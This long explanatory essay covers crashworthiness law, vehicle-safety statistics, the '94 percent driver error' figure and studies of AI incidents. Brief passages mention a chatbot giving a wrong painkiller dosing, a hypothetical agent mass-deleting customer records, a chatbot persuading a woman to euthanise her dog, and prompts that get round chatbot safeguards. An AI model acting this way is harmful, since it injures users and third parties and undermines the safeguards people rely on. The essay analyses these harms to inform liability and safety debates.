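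An expert for Daly's family testified that part of the fence had pressed the exposed button on the door handle, and the family showed that other cars of the period had safer latches. GM's experts replied that the impact would have forced the door open even with those latches. If GM's experts were right, the design had made no difference and GM owed nothing, but if the family's expert was right, almost all of the loss was enhanced injury.

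### Does the driver's own fault reduce the award?

GM also pointed out that Daly had used neither his shoulder harness nor the door lock, and was allegedly drunk. The jury heard this evidence and found for GM.

The California Supreme Court reversed the verdict because the jurors might have thought that Daly's carelessness barred the claim. But it decided that in future cases a user's carelessness could reduce an award under strict liability. Opponents said that a user's fault couldn't be compared with a maker's strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Justice Richardson admitted that "equitable apportionment" of the loss would be a more accurate name than comparative fault. However, courts had long reduced awards to careless sailors injured on unseaworthy ships, where the shipowner's liability was also strict, and juries had done this without serious difficulty.

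Opponents also worried that manufacturers would have less reason to make their products safe. Richardson answered that a manufacturer could not assume its victims would be careless, since a defect might just as easily injure a blameless person, who would recover in full. But reducing careless victims' awards still weakens the manufacturer's reason to fix a defect, though it does not remove it. If half of the victims are careless and their otherwise equal awards are cut by 40 percent, the manufacturer pays 20 percent less in total.

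Another part of the ruling helped manufacturers. Richardson held that a jury should judge the design of the car as a whole, including its safety equipment. The harness could therefore count as evidence that the design was crashworthy. If the jury still found a defect, Daly's failure to wear the harness could reduce any award.

Some courts have refused to count the driver's fault. The Florida Supreme Court held in *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001) that fault for the original crash would not ordinarily reduce an award for enhanced injury. The Florida Legislature's *Final Bill Analysis* explains that Florida courts treated the crash and the enhanced injury as separate incidents. The legislature overruled the decision in 2011. Under the current statute, the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), juries must consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident, and a claimant who is more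 than 50 percent at fault recovers nothing.

In 2017, South Carolina's highest court sided with the injured person in a case against GM. Quimbee's *Donze v. General Motors, LLC* describes a pickup truck fire that killed one man and burned Reid Donze over 80 percent of his body. Donze blamed GM for placing the fuel tank outside the truck's frame. GM argued that Donze had been impaired and should receive no compensation, or at least reduced compensation. The court rejected both arguments. According to JD Supra, the ruling covers claims for strict liability and for breach of implied warranty, an unstated promise that a product is fit for use.

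The best argument for the South Carolina rule is that manufacturers have to build crashworthy cars because drivers make mistakes, so reducing an award for such a mistake weakens the duty in the cases where people most need it. Against the rule, both the crash and the badly placed tank caused Donze's burns, and if GM pays the whole cost of drunk drivers' enhanced injuries, careful buyers will pay some of it through higher prices.

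A driver's carelessness can also make the injury worse without causing the crash, as when someone doesn't wear a seat belt. In the Fourth Circuit case *Wickersham v. Ford Motor Company* (2021), a driver hit a tree in South Carolina and suffered severe facial injuries. His family blamed a defective airbag, while Ford said he had been out of position when it deployed. The jury found for the family but put him 30 percent at fault for his injuries. The trial judge nonetheless told the jurors not to reduce the damages.

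The choice of rule can make a large difference. Suppose a driver runs into a wall and suffers $1,000,000 in damages, of which $300,000 would have occurred even in a reasonably safe car. The manufacturer doesn't owe that $300,000 under any of these rules. The remaining $700,000 is the enhanced injury. If the jury assigns the driver 40 percent of the responsibility for it, a state that reduces awards for the driver's fault will deduct $280,000.

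| How the state treats the driver's fault | Driver's share of the enhanced injury | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Not counted | $700,000 |
| Reduces the award in proportion | 40% | $420,000 |
| Reduces the award in proportion | 60% | $280,000 |
| Bars the claim above 50% | 60% | $0 |

### Can courts judge software by how safely it fails?

In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the legal scholar Bryan Choi proposed extending the doctrine to software that controls physical things, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and medical devices. Some scholars wanted the makers of these products to pay for every accident their software caused. Others wanted to protect the makers from ruinous lawsuits, and a third group thought existing law would be adequate. Choi argued that the three groups would not agree as long as liability depended on whether the code was free of errors.

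Nobody can guarantee error-free code in a complex program. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes Choi's warning that even after unlimited spending on quality, a program could contain "errors so basic a jury would be appalled". Because even careful programmers make obvious errors, a court cannot easily tell from the error whether the company took reasonable care. A jury that sees an obvious error, however, will naturally conclude that the programmer was careless.

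Choi proposed treating software errors as statistically inevitable, as *Larsen* treated collisions. A company would be liable only if it had failed to build in adequate fault tolerance, meaning features that limit the damage after an error has begun. A court would examine only that part of the design.

Engineers have worked on software fault tolerance since the 1970s, and the basic techniques are fairly simple. One is the exception handler, which is code that responds to a recognised problem by doing something safe instead of continuing with bad data. In an insulin pump, it could respond to a missing blood-sugar reading. It won't help if the reading is there but the program does the arithmetic wrong and calculates a dose of 60 units for a patient who normally needs six.

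A recovery block can catch some errors of that kind. *N-Version Programming* (2009) explains that the system runs one version of the code and checks whether the result is acceptable. If it isn't, the system runs another version and checks that result too. The pump could reject any dose above 15 units and switch to a simpler program. If that also failed the check, the pump could stop and sound an alarm. But if the first program wrongly calculated a dose of 12 units, the check would let it through.

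Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority result, a method called N-version programming. If three versions each make an independent error once in a thousand runs, at least two will be wrong at the same time in only about three runs in a million. But if all three teams misread the same instruction, their programs will be wrong together and the majority vote won't help. Three copies of one program would be no better, because they would all contain the same design error.

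### How good is the analogy?

GM did not cause Larsen's collision, so it was reasonable to hold it responsible only for making the injury worse, whereas a software company wrote the code that failed. *Larsen* also added to carmakers' existing liability for crashes caused by defects such as a broken wheel or a faulty brake. Choi would instead have courts base software companies' liability "solely" on fault tolerance, so a person injured by a basic error could recover nothing if the company had adequate safeguards that happened not to catch it.

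Choi replies, reasonably, that courts cannot reliably identify careless errors, so making companies pay for them will not improve their code. This argument supports limiting negligence claims more than limiting strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness.

A duty to reduce harm may also grow as the technology improves. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), Marchant and Bazzi argued that a self-driving car can detect dangers so well that a lawyer could say it should have avoided almost any crash, including one that somebody else caused. In 2017 a motorcyclist hit one of GM's self-driving cars in San Francisco. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, who sued anyway, and GM settled on undisclosed terms. Marchant and Bazzi feared that manufacturers would bear a growing share of liability even as crashes became fewer, and that this would delay safer cars. One settlement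 is weak evidence of such a shift in liability, since companies also settle to avoid publicity and legal costs.

Trained models such as chatbots raise a further problem, because most fault-tolerance techniques depend on noticing that something has gone wrong. Ana's chatbot told her to take a painkiller every two hours in an ordinary, confidently worded sentence, without crashing or displaying an error message. An automatic check could still have compared the reply with the packet's instructions and, like a recovery block, substituted those instructions if the two differed.

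An answer to someone who asks whether a chest pain can wait until Monday would be much harder to check. There is no number on a packet to compare it with, and a reliable checker would need the medical judgement that the chatbot lacked. The pharmacy could use a second model as the checker, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, like programming teams that misread the same instruction. A checker that caught eight out of ten dangerous answers would still prevent many injuries, but a court would have to decide whether that was adequate, which is much the same cost-benefit judgement that Choi hoped to simplify.

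It may also be impossible to separate the enhanced injury from the rest. If a reasonable check would have blocked the chatbot's answer, it would have prevented Ana's whole injury. All of the injury then counts as "enhanced", and the doctrine adds little to an ordinary design-defect claim against the chatbot's maker.

Choi's later work pays more attention to the people who build AI systems. In a 2024 article quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, he argued for negligence liability because it directs scrutiny at the people who create and manage the systems. Courts would again face the difficult question of whether those people had been careful enough, though they could still treat missing safeguards as evidence of carelessness.

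The analogy works better for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, because the company that designs an agent can limit what it is able to do even without being able to detect its errors. Suppose an agent starts deleting a business's customer records by mistake and deletes 10,000 before anyone notices. If a reasonable design would have required human approval after the first 100, the other 9,900 deletions are the enhanced injury. The business would not have to prove why the model went wrong, just as Larsen did not have to prove that GM had caused his collision.

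## Did redesigning cars save more lives than correcting drivers?

Deaths in cars and light trucks per mile driven in the United States fell 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Because roads, drivers and medicine also changed, Charles Kahane, a statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tried to isolate the effect of changes to vehicles. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane (2015) estimated that these changes saved 613,501 lives over that period. Seat belts accounted for more than half of those lives, but they usually work only if someone fastens them.

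### How many lives did safer cars save?

Kahane estimated how many lives safety features had saved by working backwards from the number of people who died. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions with other vehicles, in cars with airbags. Earlier NHTSA studies had found that airbags cut a belted driver's risk of death in such crashes by 25.3 percent, so about 510 would have died without airbags. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so 879 would have died without belts as well. Energy-absorbing steering columns cut it by 12.1 percent, so 1,000 would have died in cars with 1960 technology. In this example, the three features saved an estimated 619 drivers. Kahane applied this method to federal records of fatal crashes from 1975 onwards and extended the estimates back to 1960.

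| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Does someone have to fasten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | Yes, except automatic belts |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 | No |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | No |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | No |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | No |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | No |
| Child seats | 9,891 | Yes |
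| All others | 42,150 | No |

Nobody can identify the 619 drivers in the example, and Kahane calls the inference "a leap of faith". The percentages behind the inference are better supported. NHTSA mostly obtained them by comparing crashes involving cars of the same model built just before and just after a feature was added, and later checks on belts and airbags gave similar results. The agency was evaluating its own standards, but it did not always favour new equipment. It studied daytime running lights, found no significant effect, and then refused GM's request to make them compulsory.

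To reach the total, Kahane also assumed that people would have driven just as far, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars. He concedes that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits. Because he counted features that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them, the figure doesn't measure what regulation achieved.

Safer vehicles explain only about half of the fall in the death rate from its 1960 level. According to Kahane, vehicle technology cut the risk of death per mile by 56 percent, and all other factors together cut it by 57 percent. Because the two effects multiply, the death rate fell to 19 percent of its 1960 level (44 percent of 43 percent). The other factors include motorways, drink-driving laws, faster ambulances and the ageing of the baby boomers, who began driving in the 1960s and had passed their most dangerous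 years by the mid-1970s.

These figures can't show whether changing cars saved more lives than changing drivers, because Kahane counted the growth in belt-wearing among the gains from vehicles. Most of the gain from other factors came before 1983, while most of the gain from vehicles came later. Kahane warns that population changes may hide some of the later progress in driver behaviour.

Electronic stability control is one of the best-tested safety features that need no help from the driver. When a car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to keep it on course, often without the driver noticing. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, Kahane (2014) compared vehicles built in the last few years before their model got the system with those built in the first few years after. Fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those that hit pedestrians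 or cyclists, fell by 38 percent for cars and 56 percent for light trucks, relative to a control group made up mostly of crashes in which the driver was not at fault. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used a different method that included non-fatal crashes and found a 47.7 percent lower risk of crashes that began with a single vehicle rolling over. *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that the system saved 1,949 vehicle occupants in 2015.

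### Can training make drivers safer?

The largest experiment in driver education took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, around 1980. Researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 high school students to an intensive course of about 70 hours, a much shorter course, or no school course. Random assignment mattered because teenagers who choose lessons may already be more careful than those who don't.

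The intensive course improved students' knowledge and skills, according to NHTSA. In the first six months its graduates also had fewer crashes per licensed driver, but they got their licences sooner. *Driver Education and Teen Crashes and Traffic Violations* reports that this cancelled out the benefit. A later analysis by Adrian Lund and colleagues counted every student, licensed or not, and found that those assigned to the intensive course were about 11 percent more likely to crash than those assigned to no course. Other analyses, some following the students for up to six years, gave conflicting results on whether the course had any lasting benefit.

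Roberts (2001) reviewed three randomised trials of school driver education and found no evidence that it reduced crashes. According to Streetsblog USA's *Does Driver's Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025), Georgia state auditors found in 2024 that the state's teen driver education programme was not producing safer drivers, though the programme was also outdated and fell short of national standards.

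Some evidence favours training. Public Health Post's *Get Behind the Wheel* describes a study of 130,000 new drivers in Ohio, where people who wait until they are 18 can skip the training that younger applicants need. Drivers licensed at 16 had a first-year crash rate 19 percent lower than those licensed at 18. But this was not a randomised trial, and the younger drivers also faced restrictions on driving at night and carrying passengers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the restrictions.

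Such restrictions are part of graduated licensing, which lets beginners drive in riskier conditions only as they gain experience. A 2006 national study by Li-Hui Chen and colleagues found that graduated licensing reduced 16-year-olds' involvement in fatal crashes by 11 percent on average, and by around 20 percent where the rules were most comprehensive. Some places let teenagers out of the restrictions early if they took a driving course. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that this raised crash rates.

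Graduated licensing may postpone some fatal crashes. Scott Masten and colleagues found in 2011 that states with strong programmes had 26 percent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers, relative to population, but 12 percent more among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions, and others had less practice.

Police enforcement also changed behaviour, particularly drinking and driving. Lessons had done little, but drivers did respond when they thought the police might catch them. A 2002 review by Randy Elder and colleagues found that roadside sobriety checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by about a fifth. According to Kahane, the share of American road deaths that involved an alcohol-impaired driver fell from more than 40 percent to 31 percent between 1984 and 2012. Over the same period, the drinking age rose, the legal alcohol limit fell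 and public attitudes changed, so checkpoints account for only part of that decline.

### Why did seat belts need two kinds of rule?

The first federal standards required carmakers to fit seat belts. The belts worked well, but user behavior limited their benefit. In the early 1980s, only about one American driver in seven wore one.

NHTSA first tried to increase seat belt use through design. Most 1974 models would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, which even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger, and before the end of 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it.

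The alternative was "passive" protection, such as airbags or belts that closed automatically, which works without any action by the occupant. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and the government ordered carmakers to start introducing it in 1982 models. The carmakers objected to the cost of airbags and planned to fit automatic belts in nearly all their cars. Many of these belts would be easy to detach, so NHTSA decided in 1981 that people might not use them and withdrew the rule.

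Insurance companies sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the withdrawal unlawful. If NHTSA thought people would detach automatic belts, it had to explain why it had not considered requiring airbags, which nobody has to fasten.

Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, responded in 1984 with a compromise. Carmakers would have to phase in passive protection unless states containing two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by 1989. This gave the industry a strong reason to campaign for laws that made users responsible for buckling up, and it spent millions of dollars doing so. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and many other states followed. Too few of these laws met Dole's conditions to cancel the requirement, so Americans got both belt laws and passive protection.

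Belt laws produced the fastest improvement in the period Kahane studied. Vehicle technologies saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988, mainly because millions of people began fastening belts that had been in their cars for years. The laws could work only because a design rule had put belts in cars, and that rule achieved much less than it could have until the laws got people to wear them.

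Congress later made airbags compulsory. By 2012 they were saving an estimated 2,930 people a year, far fewer than the 12,000 in the 1977 forecast for passive protection. The main reason is probably that 86 percent of people wore belts by then, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. Belts saved about 15,500 people that year.

Airbags also depended on users. The federal crash test required them to protect an unbelted adult at 30 miles per hour, so early bags inflated with great force. Between 1990 and 2008 they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Most of the victims were unbelted or wrongly positioned. Parents could protect children by putting them in the back, properly restrained, but that required the cooperation that airbags were supposed to make unnecessary. Manufacturers then introduced gentler bags, and later bags that adjusted or switched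 off for a small passenger.

### Do safer cars make people drive more dangerously?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that federal safety standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers weigh the risk of a crash against the benefits of driving faster or paying less attention. If a padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, the driver may take more risks. Some of the extra crashes would kill pedestrians, whom the dashboard does not protect.

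Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American road death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then used it to project the death rate after 1965 without the new standards. Engineering studies implied that deaths should have been about 20 percent higher without the safety devices, but his projection closely matched the actual death rate up to 1972. Within that total, he found signs that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians were dying, as his theory predicted.

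Drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel completely the benefit of a feature that halves their chance of dying in a crash. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman had not separated cars that met the standards from vehicles that did not. Robertson made that comparison in 1981 and found fewer deaths among occupants of regulated cars and no offsetting rise in pedestrian deaths. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that Peltzman's result depended heavily on the mathematical form of his model. With a different but equally reasonable form, the same data suggested that the standards had saved lives.

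Peltzman may also have looked for an effect too early. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies prevented only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, because so many older cars were still on the road. An effect that small is hard to detect by comparing actual deaths with a projection. However, Kahane assumes that driving behaviour stayed the same, so this method alone can't refute Peltzman.

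Later research has mostly found that riskier driving does not fully cancel out the benefits of safety features. In a 2003 study of state belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher belt use reduced total deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. They also found that belts saved considerably fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. If stability control encouraged reckless driving, cars fitted with it should hit more pedestrians. Kahane found that these cars had 4.7 percent more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, but the increase was well within the range of chance.

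Drivers do sometimes take more risks in safer cars. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and braked harder, and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. A taxi driver can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn to rely on them, but gets no such feedback from a stronger door latch. Peltzman was right that engineers should not assume drivers' behaviour will stay the same, but the evidence suggests that riskier driving usually offsets only part of the protection, if any.

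### How does Sweden divide responsibility?

Sweden took the argument for redesign further than the United States did. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Users must still obey the rules. But if they fail to, through lack of knowledge, willingness or ability, and people could be hurt as a result, the "system designers", including road authorities and carmakers, must do more to protect those people. Under Vision Zero, designers should plan for drivers' mistakes even if those mistakes cause 94 percent of crashes, as is often claimed.

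Planning starts with what a human body can survive. Where cars and pedestrians mix, the recommended speed limit is 30 kilometres per hour (about 19 miles per hour), because most people survive being hit at that speed. Where cars could meet head-on at high speed, engineers put a barrier between them. Sweden rebuilt many rural roads with a steel cable down the middle and an overtaking lane that alternates between the two directions. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across the middle of such a road hits the cable instead of an oncoming lorry. Evaluations found that deaths on these roads fell by more than 75 percent.

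In 2022 the US Department of Transportation adopted a wider version of this policy, the Safe System approach. It combines safer roads, vehicles, speeds and behaviour with better emergency care, so that a failure in one part need not be fatal. Under Vision Zero, designers are mainly responsible for preventing future deaths. The policy did not make Swedish road engineers personally liable for crashes, and Swedish drivers can still go to prison for dangerous driving.

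About 210 people died on Swedish roads in 2024, or 2.0 per 100,000 people. The American rate that year was about 11.5. Americans drive much more, but even per mile driven, their death rate was roughly three times Sweden's.

Vision Zero cannot be credited with the whole difference. Sweden's death rate was already much lower in 1997, at about 6 per 100,000 compared with nearly 16 in the United States. The Swedish rate has since fallen by about two-thirds and the American rate by about a quarter. But other European countries also made large gains under varying policies, and Sweden missed its first major target, with 471 deaths in 2007 against a goal of no more than 270. The cable barriers provide stronger evidence because researchers could compare deaths on particular roads before and after the change.

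American traffic deaths have also fallen recently. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to 36,640 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, the second-lowest half-year rate on record. The agency's 2026 safety plan emphasizes police enforcement against dangerous drivers, but the decline began before the plan existed. The plan also supports blood transfusions by ambulance crews, which can save people regardless of what caused the crash.

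### Who did safer cars leave out?

Of the 613,501 people saved in Kahane's estimate, only about 2,900 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, whom cars avoided hitting because of better brakes and stability control. Nearly all the other technologies, such as seat belts, protected only people inside vehicles.

American pedestrian deaths fell from about 8,000 in 1980 to about 4,100 in 2009, while seat belts and airbags were becoming more common. That is hard to reconcile with Peltzman's fear that protected drivers would kill more pedestrians, although people may also have been walking less. Deaths then rose, reaching about 7,600 in 2022.

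*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) reports that pedestrians made up 15.5 percent of American road deaths in 2015 and 18 percent in 2024. Over that period, pedestrian deaths rose by 29 percent and all other road deaths by 7 percent. NHTSA estimates that 6,529 pedestrians died in 2025, 8 percent fewer than in 2024. Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 deaths from state counts, which can include deaths on private property and deaths more than 30 days after a crash. Streetsblog California's *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again But More Needs to Be Done* (2026) points out that deaths inside cars are falling much faster than deaths outside them. According to NHTSA, deaths among occupants of cars and light trucks fell by 10 percent in 2025, while cyclist deaths rose by 4 percent.

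Collisions with pedestrians also seem more likely to be fatal than they used to be. Jackson and colleagues calculate that 4 percent of them were fatal in 2015 and 10.1 percent in 2024. Part of that increase may come from a change in the data, since NHTSA replaced its national crash survey in 2016. Vehicle shape may also contribute. The report cites IIHS research in which tall, blunt front ends were associated with a 43.6 percent higher risk of death for pedestrians than low, sloping ones. Another possible cause is that, in some states, more of these crashes now happen on fast rural roads.

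Vehicle shape is a design choice, and pedestrians have no more say in it than they did in the 1960s. European rules have required new car models to pass pedestrian-impact tests since 2005. NHTSA did not propose a standard to protect pedestrians' heads from bonnets until 2024.

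## If most incidents involve a user's error, is the user to blame?

The claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes comes from misreading a real statistic. In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), Santokh Singh reported that researchers had assigned the "critical reason" for a crash to a driver in an estimated 94 percent of cases, to a vehicle in 2 percent, and to the road or weather in another 2 percent. The rest were unknown.

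Between July 2005 and December 2007, the researchers listened to emergency radio channels and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it, so that they could question drivers and witnesses while memories were fresh. They investigated only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance and left at least one car or light truck needing a tow. The final sample of about 5,470 crashes represented roughly 2.2 million across the country.

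For each crash, the researchers identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car drifting into another lane. They could normally choose only one "critical reason" for that event, which was its immediate reason and often the last failure in the chain leading to the crash. A driver is usually the last person able to prevent a crash, so looking for the last failure will usually identify one by the driver.

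A crash described in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) shows how much this rule leaves out. A woman in a pickup truck sped up to overtake a minivan in heavy rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had only 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers recorded the worn tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions. The 94 percent figure therefore counts this crash wholly as a driver's error. The researchers did not blame drivers automatically. When a driver went past a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered, they assigned the critical reason to the road. But they had to choose a single critical reason for each crash, even when several applied.

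The 2 percent for vehicles is also less reliable than it looks. Nobody inspected the cars in detail at the scene, and the researchers mostly noticed faults visible from outside, such as bad tyres. The survey also dealt only with why cars crashed. A head-on collision drove Erling Larsen's steering shaft back into his head, but the figures would not have included the shaft because it had no part in causing the crash.

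### How did a "critical reason" become a cause?

Singh warned readers in the 2015 note not to take the critical reason as the cause of a crash, or as a finding of fault against the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings. Officials did so anyway. NHTSA's own website said that 94 percent of serious crashes were "due to human error", in a passage promoting automated vehicles. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, cited the figure on television in January 2018, according to Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020). In Maine, a resident used the survey to argue to state legislators that vehicle safety inspections were pointless, since mechanical failure caused only 2 percent of accidents. The survey was especially poor evidence for this because its researchers had not inspected the vehicles properly.

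Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), asked the government to stop using the 94 percent figure. The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, but has no power to regulate. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, she called the figure dangerous because "it relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety". Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reported that NHTSA removed the figure within days, shortly before the Department of Transportation adopted the Safe System approach.

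Similar figures had circulated for decades. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Smith (2013) collected several sources for the claim that human error plays at least some part in about 90 percent of crashes. He considered the Tri-Level Study, published in 1979, the most thorough. David Shinar, who worked on that study, later complained that people often cited it for the wrong reason. In remarks quoted by Visual Expert, a human factors website, he explained that the study had identified cases where different behaviour would have prevented the accident. That makes the behaviour a cause in the ordinary sense, but better tyres, a wider road or an automatic brake might have prevented the same accident. Because one crash can be preventable in several ways, the shares of crashes that each measure could have prevented can add up to far more than 100 percent, and a survey that allows only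 one reason per crash hides this.

### What do counts of AI incidents measure?

Researchers who study harm from AI mostly rely on public databases, where volunteers and staff record incidents reported in the news. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues went through two of these databases by hand for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and found 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

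Two of the researchers classified every incident by the type of output, the harm, who suffered it, and the "failure mode" that led to it. They defined a failure mode as the technical or user issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm. This resembles NHTSA's last failure in the chain, but with an important improvement, since the researchers could record as many failure modes as applied. When a lawyer filed a court document citing cases that a chatbot had invented, they recorded both the chatbot's false output and the lawyer's failure to check it, and judged that the harm required both.

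Li and colleagues linked 301 of the 499 incidents, or 60 percent, to how someone used the system. They linked 118 to its development and testing, 112 to its design (mostly the collection and use of training data), and nine to its release. The counts total more than 499 because some incidents fell under several headings.

The 60 percent figure for AI and the 94 percent figure for car crashes describe very different behaviour. Most of the drivers in NHTSA's survey had failed to notice something or had misjudged a situation. Of the 301 use-related AI incidents, 198 involved malicious use, such as fraud, fake pornography of real people, and faked recordings of politicians. In another 80, people used AI without saying so or where it was unwelcome, as when students cheated. The category closest to a driver's lapse is "improper use", which meant relying on AI for professional or regulated work without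 properly reviewing the output. It accounts for only 23 incidents, less than 5 percent of all the incidents.

In most incidents, the harm also fell on third parties, such as a woman whose face appeared in a fake pornographic video, or on communities and society at large, rather than on the user. When users themselves were harmed, the most common failure was a false statement by the system. A rule that users must accept the risks of the tools they choose would do little for most victims, because they had not chosen the tool.

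The categories also affect the result. Li and colleagues counted a failure of safety guardrails in only 13 incidents, but their definition covers safety features that fail or cause new problems and seems to leave out safeguards that a developer never built. They recorded a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use in only six incidents. Someone who thinks image generators should refuse to undress photographs of real people would probably blame the missing safeguard in many of the incidents the study lists under malicious use. The researchers caution that they often could not establish causes from public information. Where an outcome was unknown, they assumed the worst, as in the case of a woman who put down her dog after a chatbot convinced her to.

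### Six ways that AI causes harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used one of the same databases but reached a different conclusion. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents to work out how the harm came about, then tested the resulting categories on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
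|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | An app that makes fake nude images |
| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users fake hateful remarks in celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Faulty face recognition leads to a wrongful arrest |
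| Failures of human oversight | A supervisor does not catch or correct the system's error | Reviewers accept false accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in an unsuitable setting | Scheduling software gives shop staff erratic hours |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional. These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because Hoffmann included older and simpler systems, such as face recognition and driver assistance, which are harder to use for fraud. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious and most of the victims were users. They attribute the difference between that study's findings and their own to generative AI. The method may also explain some of it, because the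 earlier researchers used language models to sort the incidents.

The two studies can also classify the same incident differently, one as the user's fault and the other as the developer's. Li and colleagues classify fake pornography as malicious use. Hoffmann classifies it as harm by design if the developer made the app for that purpose, and as misuse if the user abused an ordinary image generator. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, nearly a quarter, she could not tell which applied because nobody outside knew what system the culprit had used. How those incidents are classified could shift a large share of the blame between users and developers.

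Both studies depend on what journalists choose to report. Newspapers are more likely to cover a faked video of a celebrity than a worker who pastes a wrong figure from a chatbot into a spreadsheet, and the worker has reasons to hide the mistake. Companies seldom have to publish faults they discover in testing. The databases also record separate events, so they miss gradual harms such as students learning less over time. The AI Incident Database, which both studies used, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but no one can calculate a rate from that without knowing how many times people used AI without harm. The shares are useful for finding kinds of harm and comparing how they happen, but they are poor estimates of how common each kind is.

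### What is a moral crumple zone?

It is unclear how much the supervisors in Hoffmann's category of failed oversight could have done. In one of her examples, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings it examined as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they agreed to invalidate more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. The reviewers were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they seem to have deferred to it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

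The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones collapse in a crash and absorb the force before it reaches the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, even when the operator had little control over what happened.

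Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light meant only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. They then made things worse by reducing the emergency water supply. The operators made serious mistakes, as early accounts emphasised, but the control panel had misled them.

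Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Because automation had taken over the routine flying, the pilots had become less prepared for the rare emergencies they still had to handle.

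Some operators have plenty of control and are simply careless, and calling them crumple zones would excuse them too quickly. Blame should depend on what the person knew, how long they had to act, and whether people can normally do what the job required. Driver-assistance systems require drivers to watch a machine passively for long periods, which Hoffmann notes people do poorly. NHTSA also found many crashes in which the car's automation had handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for even a very alert driver to do much.

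### Why did two agencies disagree about the same Tesla crash?

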